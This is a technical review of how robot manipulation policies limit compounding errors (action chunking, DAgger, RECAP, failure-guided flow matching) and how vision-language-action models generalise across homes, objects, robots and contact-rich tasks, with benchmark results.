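Many robot developers already use two techniques that avoid exponential error growth under the right conditions. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) work out those conditions in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*.

One technique for limiting error growth is to predict actions in chunks, as π0 does with 50 actions at a time. While the robot carries out a chunk, the policy does not respond to new images, so it cannot respond to them wrongly. If the arm and its controller are stable, they also shrink the existing error. Suppose the policy's response at the start of a chunk can make an error five times as large, and the arm then removes a tenth of the remaining error at each step. After 16 steps, the error is $5 \times 0.9^{16} \approx 0.93$ times its size before the chunk. With shorter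 chunks, the error could grow each time the policy responded.

Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the squared error when the robot performs the task stays within a constant multiple of the squared error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. The chunks can be fairly short, since the required length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. But the robot must carry out each whole chunk for the guarantee to apply. It doesn't apply if the robot predicts 16 actions, executes one and predicts again. In a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate.

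More frequent feedback is therefore not always safer, but a robot in the middle of a chunk will be slow to respond if someone moves the holder. The guarantee also requires the arm to be stable without the policy. Zhang and colleagues say that in manipulation this usually means the policy sends gripper positions and a fast low-level controller tracks them.

One recommendation for systems that are not stable by themselves is to add noise to the demonstrations. As the operator steers, software adds a small random nudge to each command before the arm carries it out, but the recording keeps the original command. The data then include many small deviations, each paired with the operator's correction. Some demonstrations should stay free of noise, because constant nudging shifts the average path and the policy would learn the shifted one. The proof behind this method assumes that the robot's motion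 responds smoothly to its commands, which stops being true when, for example, the tip of a pen hits the rim of its holder. On a simulated running robot, the method did about as well as methods that repeatedly return to the expert for more data.

### The same argument about language models

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used a similar calculation to argue that language models are bound to fail at long answers. If each token has an independent probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable ones, an answer of $n$ tokens remains acceptable with probability

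$$(1-e)^n.$$

For $e = 0.001$, that is 61% after 500 tokens and 0.7% after 5,000.

The usual reply is that a model can recover from a wrong token. It can, for example, write a faulty line in a calculation and then correct it. Suppose that a system in an error state recovers with probability $r$ at each step. In the long run, it spends a share $e/(e+r)$ of its time in error. If recovery takes 20 steps on average, $r$ is 0.05 and the share is about 2%. In the 500-step example, the expected number of steps in error falls from 107 to about 9.

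Errors can also compound in text. Ross and colleagues quote a formula from a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a program learns to predict a sequence from the correct previous outputs, then has to predict from its own. With $e = 0.001$, the formula gives about 92 wrong outputs in 500. The formula matches a sequence in which one mistake reverses every later output until a second mistake reverses them back. But in Foster and colleagues' text generation experiments, performance depended little on length, although they call these results "more nuanced" than the others.

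The recovery calculation also applies to robots, but a high $r$ is harder to achieve. If the pen has rolled off the table, a fixed arm may be unable to retrieve it, in which case $r$ is zero. Even where recovery is physically possible, a policy trained only on clean demonstrations has had few examples of it to learn from.

### Training on the states the robot reaches

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is a method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell designed to supply those examples. It works in rounds:

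1. An expert performs the task, and a first policy learns from the recordings.
2. The policy controls the robot, and the system records the states it reaches, including the bad ones.
3. The expert gives the action that would have been right in each of those states.
4. The new pairs of states and actions join all the earlier data, and a new policy learns from the whole set.
5. After several repetitions of steps 2 to 4, the developers keep the policy that does best in validation.

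*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert's job in step 3 as answering the question "Do I agree with the learner's action?" If the policy tends to stop two millimetres to the left of the pen, the next round of data contains many images from that position, each labelled with a move to the right. In early rounds the expert can also take some of the actions, because a poor policy wastes time in states that a better one would never reach.

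The guarantee replaces $T^2 e$ with roughly $u T e$, where $e$ is the error rate on the states that the policy itself reaches and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over. If the expert can always repair the damage while adding no more than 5 to the total, the 500-step example comes to $5 \times 500 \times 0.001 = 2.5$. If some mistakes can't be repaired, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. The proof also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, which would be a lot to run on a physical robot. Ross and colleagues ran their tests on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros.

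Researchers disagree about whether the expert needs to respond to the learner. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, such interaction has no advantage over training on ordinary demonstrations with the logarithmic loss. Zhang and colleagues argue that noisy demonstrations, collected once, are enough when the expert's control is stable and the dynamics are smooth. Neither result covers a large model trained on imperfect data for tasks that involve contact between objects, so researchers have to settle the question by experiment.

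Step 3 is awkward on a real arm because an operator would have to give precise joint angles for a still image, without feeling how the arm responds. Developers therefore often use a variant called human-gated DAgger, in which a person watches the robot and takes over when an attempt is going wrong. They then add the recording of the takeover to the training data. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, used such corrections at Physical Intelligence and describe their limits. Taking over disrupts the movement, even expert operators vary in quality, and corrections mainly help with large mistakes and do little for subtler matters such as speed.

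### Learning from good and bad attempts

Amin and colleagues combined the corrections with reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on the outcomes of its own attempts. Their method, RECAP, produced π\*0.6, a version of the company's π0.6 model with a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model and an 860-million-parameter action expert.

A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Every step costs 1 point, and a failed attempt costs a large additional penalty. A second, smaller model, the *value function*, learns to predict the remaining score $V(o_t)$ from the images and the instruction. For an attempt that is going well, this is minus the number of steps left. The *advantage* of an action then compares what happened over the next $N$ steps with what the value function predicted:

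$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t),$$

where $r$ is the score for each step. Suppose the value function predicts 100 more steps until the pen is in the holder, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The advantage is $-10 - 80 + 100 = 10$, since ten steps did the work of twenty. If the pen slips and the prediction becomes 130, the advantage is $-40$.

RECAP turns this number into a short text input. If the advantage is above a threshold for the task, the training example includes the text "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". Human corrections are always labelled positive. The policy then learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, given their labels. When the robot is working, the label is always positive, so the policy produces the kind of action that accompanied better-than-expected progress. The label adds information about success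 to behaviour cloning without changing the basic training method. This suits flow matching, because many other reinforcement learning methods need the exact probability of an action, which flow-matching models do not readily provide.

Training started with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. For each task, Amin and colleagues added demonstrations, let the robot practise and retrained both models on everything collected for the task. Each retraining started from the original pretrained models, which kept the policy from drifting over successive rounds. For folding T-shirts and shorts, each round had 300 attempts on four robots, with no human corrections. For assembling boxes, each round had 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections.

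The table compares the results with those of the same model after training on the task's demonstrations but before practice. Throughput is successes per hour.

| Task | Time limit | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | Over 90% success after one round; throughput up 50% after two |
| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled; failures about halved |
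| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | Over 90% success; throughput more than doubled; failures about halved |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | About 90% success at folding and at labelling; throughput doubled after two rounds |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 200 seconds | 97% success after two rounds of 600 attempts |

Much of the gain was probably in speed. If the espresso robot's failures fell from about 20% to 10%, that alone would raise throughput by only an eighth. Progress was also uneven, since throughput at box assembly fell after the first round before doubling. The collar test is the clearest evidence that practice can remove a particular mistake. Amin and colleagues started the robot from a position where the earlier policy often failed, and it learned to avoid the failure without further demonstrations or corrections. In longer runs, the robot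 made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

RECAP still needs people to judge the attempts, reset the scene and sometimes take over. It also explores little, because the robot finds a better movement only if chance variation or a human correction produces one. *ExToken* (2026), a later method, focuses on exploration. It describes RECAP as offline reinforcement learning, which is another way of describing the same limitation, since the policy learns from a stored batch of attempts and does not change while the robot is practising.

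### Steering away from failed movements

Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Forward*, use failed attempts without a value function. They start with π0.5 and give it two action modules on top of one vision-language model. One learns from successful attempts and the other from failures that a trained policy produced by itself. When the robot is working, both predict a direction for turning noise into movement, $v_s$ for success and $v_f$ for failure, and the system combines them:

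$$v = v_s - \lambda v_f, \qquad \lambda = \alpha\,\bigl(1 - \cos(v_s, v_f)\bigr).$$

The cosine is 1 when the two directions are the same and $-1$ when they are opposite. Most failed attempts begin well, so both modules predict nearly the same movement on the way to the pen. $\lambda$ is then close to zero, and the failure module has little influence. If the gripper starts to drift away from the pen, the predictions diverge and $\lambda$ rises. Zheng and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1. Raising it to 5 lowered success on the two tasks they checked by five to nine percentage points.

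They also used a motion planner, software that computes a path to a goal, to turn 1,000 simulated failures into successful recoveries. The success module learned from these recoveries and 1,500 ordinary successes. The table shows success rates in percent for six simulated tasks, the last three with unfamiliar objects or clutter.

| Task | Successes only | With recoveries | With recoveries and failure module |
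|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two cubes | 71.3 | 76.7 | 84.7 |
| Put a bowl on a plate and a spoon on the bowl | 38.6 | 45.3 | 56.7 |
| Put a can and a banana on a plate | 39.3 | 56.0 | 71.3 |
| Lift an unfamiliar cylinder upright | 14.7 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| Stack two cubes among other objects | 16.0 | 41.3 | 48.0 |
| Sort unfamiliar fruit into a bowl | 10.7 | 54.7 | 64.0 |

In the unfamiliar scenes, most of the improvement came from the recoveries, the kind of data DAgger collects. The failure module added another 7 to 15 points across the six tasks. On the bowl-and-spoon task, it raised success from 38.6% to 50.7% even without any recoveries in the training data.

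In a small test on a real arm, the robot had to pick up a yellow cube from five starting positions, with ten attempts at each. The same trained model succeeded in 25 of 50 attempts with the failure module switched off and in 46 with it on. At one position, successes rose from zero to eight out of ten. The cube task is far shorter than making an espresso, so errors have little time to build up. The stronger evidence on longer tasks comes from simulation.

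## Unfamiliar rooms, objects and robots

A policy that can recover from its own mistakes may still fail when the scene is new. A robot trained with one pen on one table may have to work in a different kitchen, with a different pen and a camera mounted a little higher. Language models also get requests unlike anything in their training text, but such requests are rare because that text is much larger and more varied than the recordings used to train robots.

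### A year of robot data and 100,000 years of text

In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) measured the difference in years. He estimated that a person would need roughly 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Reading 12 trillion words at 230 words a minute without a break would take about 99,000 years, which is consistent with his estimate. The largest dataset from remotely operated robots that Goldberg knew of in August 2025 held about one year of recordings. At that rate, he wrote, collecting a robot dataset as large as ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years.

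The table compares several collections on the same scale. The 270,000 hours listed for Generalist AI, a robotics startup, is the company's own figure from November 2025.

| Collection | Approximate length | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images for a vision-language model | 100,000 years | Most subjects that people write about or photograph |
| Videos on YouTube | 35,000 years | Many human activities, without robot commands |
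| Generalist AI's manipulation data | 31 years | Thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces |
| Ambi Robotics' working machines | 22 years | Sorting packages |
| Training data for π0 | 1 year | 68 tasks on 7 types of robot |

Hours of data alone are a poor measure of how much a policy can learn about new places. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected its 22 years of data while sorting more than 100 million packages. The packages vary, but the task and surroundings barely change. A household robot would probably learn less from another hour in a kitchen already in its data than from an hour in a new one.

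Collecting demonstrations by remote operation is slow because a person has to control every movement as it happens, each attempt yields one recording, and someone must then put the objects back. In the RT-1 project, each robot produced only about 590 demonstrations a month.

Goldberg considers two easier sources of training data. Simulation works well for flying and walking but is unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make the gripper drop a glass. Online video shows plenty of people cooking and folding laundry, but precise three-dimensional hand movements are hard to recover from flat images. He therefore recommends combining learned models with conventional engineering to make robots useful at narrow jobs first, so that they collect data while they work.

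### The reply from those collecting more

Goldberg accepts that large models trained on enough data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and questions only how long it will take. The 100,000-year figure depends on collecting data at a constant rate. If the amount collected doubled every year, starting from one year's worth, the total would pass 100,000 years' worth after 17 years. A fleet of 10,000 robots working day and night would take ten years to collect that much. Generalist AI said in November 2025 that it was adding 10,000 hours of recordings a week, which is more than a year's worth.

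A robot may also need much less data than a language model. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) already get much of their knowledge of objects and words from the web, so they need robot data mainly to learn movement. Nobody has established how much robot data that requires.

To address the problem of flat images, developers who use human video record new footage with cameras worn by the person and estimate the hand positions, instead of relying on YouTube. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that adding such recordings to a VLA's training roughly doubled its performance in situations that appeared only in the human data. The benefit emerged only when the model had already learned from a sufficiently varied set of robots, scenes and tasks, so human video did not remove the need for robot data.

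Whether data would solve robotics was still an open question in 2025, when a major robotics conference closed with a formal debate on it. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the debate as *Data will solve robotics and automation*. In January 2026, Goldberg still described a massive shortage of data, especially for manipulation, in the interview *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026).

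### Why one robot's recordings do not fit another

Pooling recordings from many robots provides more data. OpenVLA, an open-source VLA with 7 billion parameters, learned from nearly a million demonstrations in one such pool, Open X-Embodiment. But the same row of numbers can represent different movements on different robots.

Take a command to move the gripper 2 centimetres along the x axis and 1 centimetre down, $a = (2, 0, -1)$. On one robot the x axis points away from the base. On another, whose base is mounted a quarter turn round, the same physical movement is

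$$a' = R\,a = (0, 2, -1),$$

where $R$ is the rotation between the two coordinate frames. If the developers leave out $R$, the second robot's gripper moves sideways instead of forwards and ends up 2.8 centimetres from where it should be, after a single command.

The movement a policy learns for each command also depends on how often its training data was recorded. A gripper travelling at 10 centimetres per second covers 2 centimetres between recordings made 5 times a second, but only 1 centimetre at 10 times a second. A policy that learned from the slower recordings and sends 10 commands a second will command the gripper to move twice as fast as the demonstrator did. Many models also output numbers between −1 and 1, which software scales to the range of movements in a particular dataset. An output of 0.5 means 1 centimetre if that range is ±2 centimetres, and 2 centimetres if it is ±4.

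Developers can correct all of these mismatches if they know about them. Other differences are physical. A longer arm reaches the pen at another angle, a wider gripper does not fit between the pen and the holder, and a cheap motor stops short of its target. The new robot may then need a different movement, which developers cannot get by converting the old recording.

### What can change between training and use

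The previous section described distribution shift that the policy causes by drifting off course. Here the shift is already there when the attempt begins. Let $c$ stand for the conditions of an attempt (the room, the objects, the instruction, the robot), $s(c)$ for the policy's chance of success in those conditions, and $q(c)$ for how often they occur. The overall success rate is

$$\sum_c q(c)\,s(c).$$

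A policy might succeed 90% of the time in rooms like those in its training data and 30% of the time in other rooms. It would then score 90% on a test that uses only familiar rooms and 60% on a test split evenly between familiar and unfamiliar ones. A single success rate therefore means little unless the test conditions are known, and it helps to consider separately the ways those conditions can differ.

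| What changes | Example with the pen | Does the right movement change? |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The table has a red cloth | No |
| Camera position | The upper camera hangs 10 centimetres further left | No, but the pen appears elsewhere in the image |
| Layout | The holder stands on the other side of the pen | Yes |
| Objects | A thick marker replaces the pen | Often, at least in the grip |
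| Wording | "Put away the thing you write with" | No |
| Order of familiar steps | Sponge first and then pen, after training on the reverse | Yes, although each part is familiar |
| Embodiment | A different arm does the job | Yes, and so does the meaning of the numbers |

As with RT-2, web training helps most with appearance and wording, and offers little help where the right movement changes.

### Homes that π0.5 had not seen

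In 2025, Physical Intelligence built π0.5, a model for controlling robots in unfamiliar homes. The company had about 400 hours of recordings of mobile two-armed robots doing housework in around 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other kinds of robot, simpler laboratory tasks and the web. The model also learned to name the next step, such as picking up a plate, before producing the movements for it.

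In kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the data, the robot put dishes in a sink, put things away in drawers and made beds. Some jobs lasted 10 to 15 minutes. The company scored progress through the steps of each task, so the results do not measure how often the robot completed a whole task.

To measure the effect of variety, the company trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 places. Performance in new homes generally rose with the number of places. The version trained on 104 places did about as well as a comparison model trained on recordings from the test homes themselves, so unfamiliarity with the home no longer reduced performance much. Models trained only on the mobile robots' recordings did markedly worse. This is good evidence that a modest number of homes can be enough for simple tidying if the model has also learned from many other sources, but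 the test covered only a few tasks and the company's own robots.

π\*0.6 later folded new garments in a new home. This was a narrower test because the model had already practised folding extensively.

### Colosseum V2: one change at a time

Tests in real homes change many things at once. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator to separate these changes. The benchmark has 28 tasks for one or two arms, from lifting a cube to capping a pen, and 19 ways of altering them. For each task, the researchers gave the policies 100 unaltered demonstrations, then ran 200 attempts under each alteration.

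The table compares π0.5 with the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a small imitation-learning policy from 2023 that starts with no prior robot training. The first row gives average success rates in percent, and the other rows give the reported drops in success rate.

| | ACT, one arm | ACT, two arms | π0.5, one arm | π0.5, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success without changes | 29.2 | 44.5 | 21.2 | 12.6 |
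| Fall with visual changes | 28.6 | 29.1 | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| Fall with a reworded instruction | 0.3 | 0.6 | 19.2 | 24.0 |
| Fall with random starting positions | 21.8 | 40.9 | 12.9 | 51.4 |

The falls cover only tasks that started with at least 10% success, so some are larger than the average in the first row. The paper also mixes percentage points with relative falls and does not always specify which. The table is therefore better for comparing the two models than for ranking the changes.

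π0.5 was much less sensitive to colours, textures, lighting and camera position, probably because its image encoder is some 40 times larger and had learned from web images. ACT's near-immunity to rewording is no achievement, since Morgan and colleagues suspect that it ignored the words. Random starting positions hurt both models, most of all with two arms. Making the handled object larger often helped, because a larger banana is easier to scoop up.

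ACT also did better than π0.5 when nothing changed. Morgan and colleagues suggest that ACT is a better specialist and π0.5 a better generalist, but the amount of training differed greatly. With one arm, ACT processed about 17 times as many examples as π0.5 (256 in each of 130,000 training steps, compared with 4 in each of 500,000). π0.5 may have needed longer to adapt. On five tasks with a real arm, ACT's relative drop in performance under each change differed from the drop in simulation by an average of 12 percentage points.

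### VLA-GAUGE: new tasks and several changes at once

*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 published VLAs without retraining them. All had learned the LIBERO tasks described earlier. The 270 simulated test scenes were divided equally among six abilities, and each model made 50 attempts in each scene. Some scenes are new combinations within the range of the LIBERO data. Others include kinds of object, layout, instruction or task that LIBERO does not contain. The table gives success rates in percent.

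| Ability tested | All models, within LIBERO's range | All models, outside it | π0.5, within | π0.5, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 45.0 | 8.3 | 71.3 | 49.1 |
| Understanding wordings | 33.2 | 7.2 | 67.0 | 42.7 |
| Everyday knowledge | 40.5 | 7.9 | 67.8 | 46.4 |
| Spatial relations | 16.0 | 8.4 | 47.9 | 47.1 |
| Choosing the right action | 34.7 | 8.4 | 75.4 | 65.6 |
| Combining several steps | 28.1 | 2.8 | 55.4 | 22.0 |
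| Average | 32.9 | 7.2 | 64.1 | 45.5 |

π0.5 accounts for more than half of the total success outside LIBERO's range. The other eleven models averaged about 4% there. One of them, SimpleVLA-RL, had a reported score of 99.1% on LIBERO and managed 8.0% over the whole of VLA-GAUGE. New combinations of steps were the hardest, with nine models at zero. Spatial relations were already difficult within the familiar range, where changing the position of an object or the direction named in the instruction was enough to cause failure.

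The time limit made the test stricter than it looks from these scores. Xiao and colleagues allowed only 1.1 times the average number of steps that a person needed, so a robot that had to try a grasp twice could run out of time and be marked as failing, even if it would have finished the task with more steps.

They then disturbed the scenes and measured how much of its original success each model kept. Changes in diffuse lighting had almost no effect on the two best models, π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA, which kept 92% or more of their success at every setting. Shifting the camera image reduced that to 64% at worst. The models kept between 30% and 91% when noise was added to the robot's movements, depending on its strength, and between 14% and 89% when the arm started in a different position. Under a 30-degree image rotation, DeepThinkVLA kept about 41 percentage points more of its success than π0.5.

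Combined disturbances were far worse:

| Disturbances applied together | Success kept, average of 12 models | Success kept, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Movement noise and a different starting position of the arm | 16.5% | 43.0% |
| Object size, movement noise, image shift and camera height | 8.5% | 17.7% |
| Eight changes, including background, lighting direction and blocked parts of the image | 2.9% | 4.9% |

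Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to the number of categories involved (vision, space and control), but the number of separate changes also rises from two to four to eight. They chose the combinations that lowered the scores of π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA the most without reducing both to zero, so the results are closer to a stress test than to an estimate of performance in ordinary use.

Training on similar cases recovered much of the lost performance. Xiao and colleagues selected 27 scenes in which every model had failed, kept 6 for testing and built 104 training scenes from the others. After training on 5,200 demonstrations in those 104 scenes, π0.5's score on the 6 test scenes rose by 72.4 percentage points. In a separate experiment, training on variations of the four-change combination raised the share of its success that π0.5 retained by 31.8 points, compared with 10.9 points for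 a larger dataset with one change at a time. The model could learn the missing behaviour, but this took thousands of demonstrations aimed at known weaknesses, and the tests repeated the same kinds of difficulty.

### Familiar words in a new command

Testing on a wheeled robot makes it easier to separate how well a model understands a command from how well it controls a gripper. Salimpour and Hazara (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?*, retrained five models to output a forward speed and a turning speed. The models were π0.5, ACT, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA (a small open-source VLA) and Nvidia's GR00T N1.6. Each learned from simulated runs, between 10 and 1,000 for most tasks.

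Changes in what the camera showed were the mildest. GR00T stayed above roughly 70% success in new scenes, from new camera angles and with new positions of the robot or its target. The commands exposed larger gaps:

- **New numbers.** After training on other distances, no model reliably carried out "Move 2.5 meters forward". An attempt counted as correct if the robot stopped within half a metre, so falling back on a familiar 2 metres would just fail.
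- **New orders.** After learning to visit a person, a cone and a chair in one order, GR00T failed when the command reversed it. π0.5 set off in the new order but did not always finish.
- **New objects.** All the models had difficulty with targets such as a sofa that had not been among the training targets. None could find Finland's flag, although a vision-language model would probably recognise it.
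- **New wordings.** GR00T and π0.5 both treated "human" as "person". Only GR00T could go to a chair described as "the object to sit on".

The failure with numbers occurred even though the wording was easy. A model can process "2.5" as text but not connect it to a distance travelled if its training data paired only a few distances with a few fixed movements. ACT and OpenVLA-OFT provide little evidence about unfamiliar conditions because they did poorly even on the trained commands.

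Extra sensors did not always help. In a task that required moving forward without hitting anything, GR00T's success rate rose from 8% with an ordinary camera to 30% with depth images and 58% with a laser scanner as well. π0.5 rose from 15% to 30% with depth images, then fell to 8% when the scanner was added. Readings from a sensor that was not in a model's pretraining data may act as one more unfamiliar input.

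### Moving a published model to another arm

The companies and universities that release VLAs usually test them on robots that appear in the training data, but other laboratories have to make them work on whatever arm they own.

Hochedel and Lalonde (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried OpenVLA on a UR5e, a common industrial arm. About 1.2% of OpenVLA's training data came from a closely related arm, the UR5. They first gave the model recorded images from that UR5 dataset and compared its output with the recorded movements. The predicted path had the right shape, but its movements were 30 to 40% too small. Hochedel and Lalonde attribute this to the division of movements into 256 bins. That seems unlikely to explain such a large error, because rounding to the nearest bin changes a value by at most half a bin, or 0.2% of the range.

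When researchers ran the model on their own robot without retraining it, the arm moved briefly in one direction and then stalled. This happened even after they copied the original table and task as closely as they could. Moving the objects made no visible difference to the arm's path.

They then built almost everything around the model from scratch. They wrote software to record the arm, turned positions into movements, synchronised the images with the joint readings, converted the files to OpenVLA's format and collected six datasets of 30 to 120 demonstrations. During retraining, OpenVLA's loss soon fell to zero and its accuracy reached 100%. When they replaced the camera images with black ones, the training curves looked much the same, so the model had probably memorised the movements.

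OpenVLA-OFT, the later version that outputs continuous movements, gave smooth predictions over short stretches but drifted from the recorded path when it was fed its own predictions. A much smaller behaviour-cloning model trained on the same data drifted less. Hochedel and Lalonde conclude that the coordinate frames, timing, image processing and coverage of the data matter more than the size of the model, though the smaller model's better result on the same data complicates this. The study reports trajectories instead of success rates, so it shows how the transfer failed but not how often.

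*RL Bootstrapping of OpenVLA-OFT for a Novel Robot Embodiment* (2026) adapted OpenVLA-OFT to a cable-driven robot through trial and error in a simulator, without any recorded demonstrations. Average success at moving in four directions rose from 34.25% to 53.50%. When a command named an object, the robot usually headed towards it but seldom met the strict test of success. The method offers a starting point for a new robot, but the resulting skill is still far from usable.

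### Retrained models on a cheap arm

*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports more success on a low-cost open-source arm with loose joints and imprecise motors. Yu and Qiu recorded 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks, retrained four models and tested each model 20 times on each task, for a total of 320 attempts. The table gives the success rates in percent. Wall-X is another pretrained VLA.

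| Task | ACT | SmolVLA | Wall-X | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a pen from left to right | 75 | 70 | 95 | 95 |
| Put a pen in a holder | 50 | 45 | 80 | 65 |
| Pack all the snacks in a box | 10 | 10 | 30 | 55 |
| Put the pink block on a plate and remove the others | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

With the holder, π0.5's success rate fell from 95% to 65%. It had three fewer successes than Wall-X, a difference that could easily be chance with 20 attempts. Failed grasps and repeated, useless movements were the most common problems for every model. Among π0.5's 35 failed attempts, 32 involved an unstable grasp and 32 a repetition loop. Yu and Qiu state that each failure received one main label, but the labels overlap in these counts, so it is unclear which problem came first. ACT more often continued as if a failed step had worked, for example by transporting an object it had not picked up.

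### Moved objects and new objects

The SO-101 tests varied the positions of objects only within the range of the demonstrations. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) reports broader tests of four models on ALOHA, a mobile robot with two arms. The tasks were wiping a dish, putting a sponge in a pot, unzipping a bag and folding shorts. One of the models, RDT-1B, is a diffusion-based VLA for two-armed robots. The table gives average success rates in percent.

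| Model | Familiar objects and places | Familiar objects, random places | New objects, random places |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 72.3 | 66.8 | 58.5 |
| ACT | 48.3 | 17.8 | 5.5 |
| RDT-1B | 13.5 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

Most of ACT's decline came from moving the objects. Its success at wiping the dish fell from 86% to 36% when the objects were moved, and to 12% when they were also new. π0 lost only 2 points on that task when the objects were moved and 4 more when they were changed. It had more trouble with the bag, where its success fell from 67% to 56% in random positions and to 37% with an unfamiliar bag. Broad pretraining thus protected π0 better against new positions than against an unfamiliar bag.

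Pretraining did not remove the need for demonstrations of the task. No model succeeded at folding shorts with 100 recordings of the task, and with 200 only π0 did, in 52% of attempts. Pretraining also did not help every model, since RDT-1B and OpenVLA-OFT did worse than ACT in familiar settings. Part of that gap may come from the training set-up, because π0 and ACT learned each task separately while the other two learned all the tasks together. The exact percentages are also somewhat uncertain, because the stated 50 attempts per test can produce only even percentages and several of the published ones are odd.

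The recurring failures came from small errors. OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B brought the gripper to roughly the right place in about 80% of attempts with moved objects, but then often missed the grasp. When the gripper missed the sponge, it was off by less than a centimetre. Other attempts failed because the gripper opened too early or too late, or because the arm drifted while blocking the camera's view of the object. In one case, the command to put the sponge in the pot triggered the dish-wiping routine.

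## Contact, force and what the cameras miss

When a robot has to fit one object into another or press it against a surface, a one-millimetre error can determine whether it succeeds. Before contact, the robot may be able to correct the error using the next camera image, but after contact the object can't move freely, and the controller turns further position error into force.

In experiments with *τ* (2026), a VLA with touch sensors, the robot was also tested without the module that processes touch. It still grasped the objects in every attempt, but its success at the full tasks, which included inserting parts and pressing a stamp, fell by 20 to 55 percentage points.

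### A plug that misses its socket

Suppose a plug has 20-millimetre pins, and the holes in the socket leave 0.5 millimetres of clearance on each side. The tips of the pins are level with the face of the socket, and the policy moves the gripper's target 20 millimetres down. The pins go in if the plug is 0.4 millimetres off to one side, but they hit the plastic and stop if it is 0.6 millimetres off and the holes have no bevelled edges.

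The target keeps moving down after the socket stops the plug. Once the arm is at rest, its spring-like controller pushes with a force equal to the stiffness times the remaining distance to the target. One test in *CompVLA* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2026) used a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre. At that stiffness, with the target 0.02 metres away, the plug presses on the socket with $500 \times 0.02 = 10$ newtons. A position-controlled arm behaves like a much stiffer spring because it keeps driving toward its target whatever is in the way. At 5,000 newtons per metre, it would press with 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram object. A sideways shift of 0.2 millimetres is enough to switch between pressing on the socket and moving almost freely, which also makes contact hard to simulate.

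A soft arm has its own problems, as the same rule shows:

| | 500 N/m | 5,000 N/m |
|---|---|---|
| Force when the pins miss the holes | 10 N | 100 N |
| Position error in open air if a cable pulls with 2 N | 4 mm | 0.4 mm |
| How far the target must lie beyond the plug to press with 15 N | 30 mm | 3 mm |

The soft arm does less damage when it misses, but the pull of the cable alone moves it outside the clearance. The last row matters because many connectors need a firm push. In a simulated test in *Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a peg moves past the first 3 millimetres only when pushed with more than 15 newtons. A peg jammed against the rim could produce the same force, so a force reading is of little use without some idea of where the peg is.

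Parés-Morlans and colleagues recorded the force during real plug insertions. In a successful one, the force was zero as the plug approached the socket, rose while the pins slid over the socket, dropped almost to zero as they entered the holes and jumped when the plug was fully in. Some attempts failed with the pins pressing against the rim. In others, the pins entered correctly but the robot stopped too early, and the plug could look fully inserted in a camera image. *PhaForce* (2026) describes another failure, in which a hard collision rotates the plug inside the gripper. Moving the gripper to the right place then no longer lines the pins up with the holes.

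Some of these failures come from training rather than missing sensors. During contact, the right movements shrink to fractions of a millimetre. A flow-matching model learns such fine adjustments mainly from training examples with little noise, but the usual training schedule includes few of these. When Parés-Morlans and colleagues sampled them about six times as often, π0.5's success rate rose from 39% to 56% across five contact tasks, and from 30% to 50% for the plug.

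### What an image cannot settle

Weight and friction show up in an image only indirectly, if at all. Take a drinks can between two fingers that each press with force $N$. The can stays in the grip if

$$2\mu N \ge mg,$$

where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction, $m$ the mass and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. With $\mu = 0.5$, a full can of 345 grams needs about 3.4 newtons from each finger, and an empty one of 15 grams needs about 0.15. The two may look identical. A grip that is right for the full can may crush the empty one, and a grip that is right for the empty can will drop the full one.

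A task like this is *partially observable*, meaning that the robot's observations do not determine the state of the world. If two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ produce the same observation $o$, then

$$o(s_1) = o(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(a \mid o(s_1), i) = \pi(a \mid o(s_2), i),$$

so the policy responds to both in the same way, even if they call for different actions.

Parés-Morlans and colleagues built a task around this problem. The robot had to push a key into a lock to the right depth, but it couldn't see inside the lock, and the keys looked the same despite having different lengths. Only a sharp rise in force showed that a key had reached the end. Without force readings, π0.5 succeeded in 15% of attempts.

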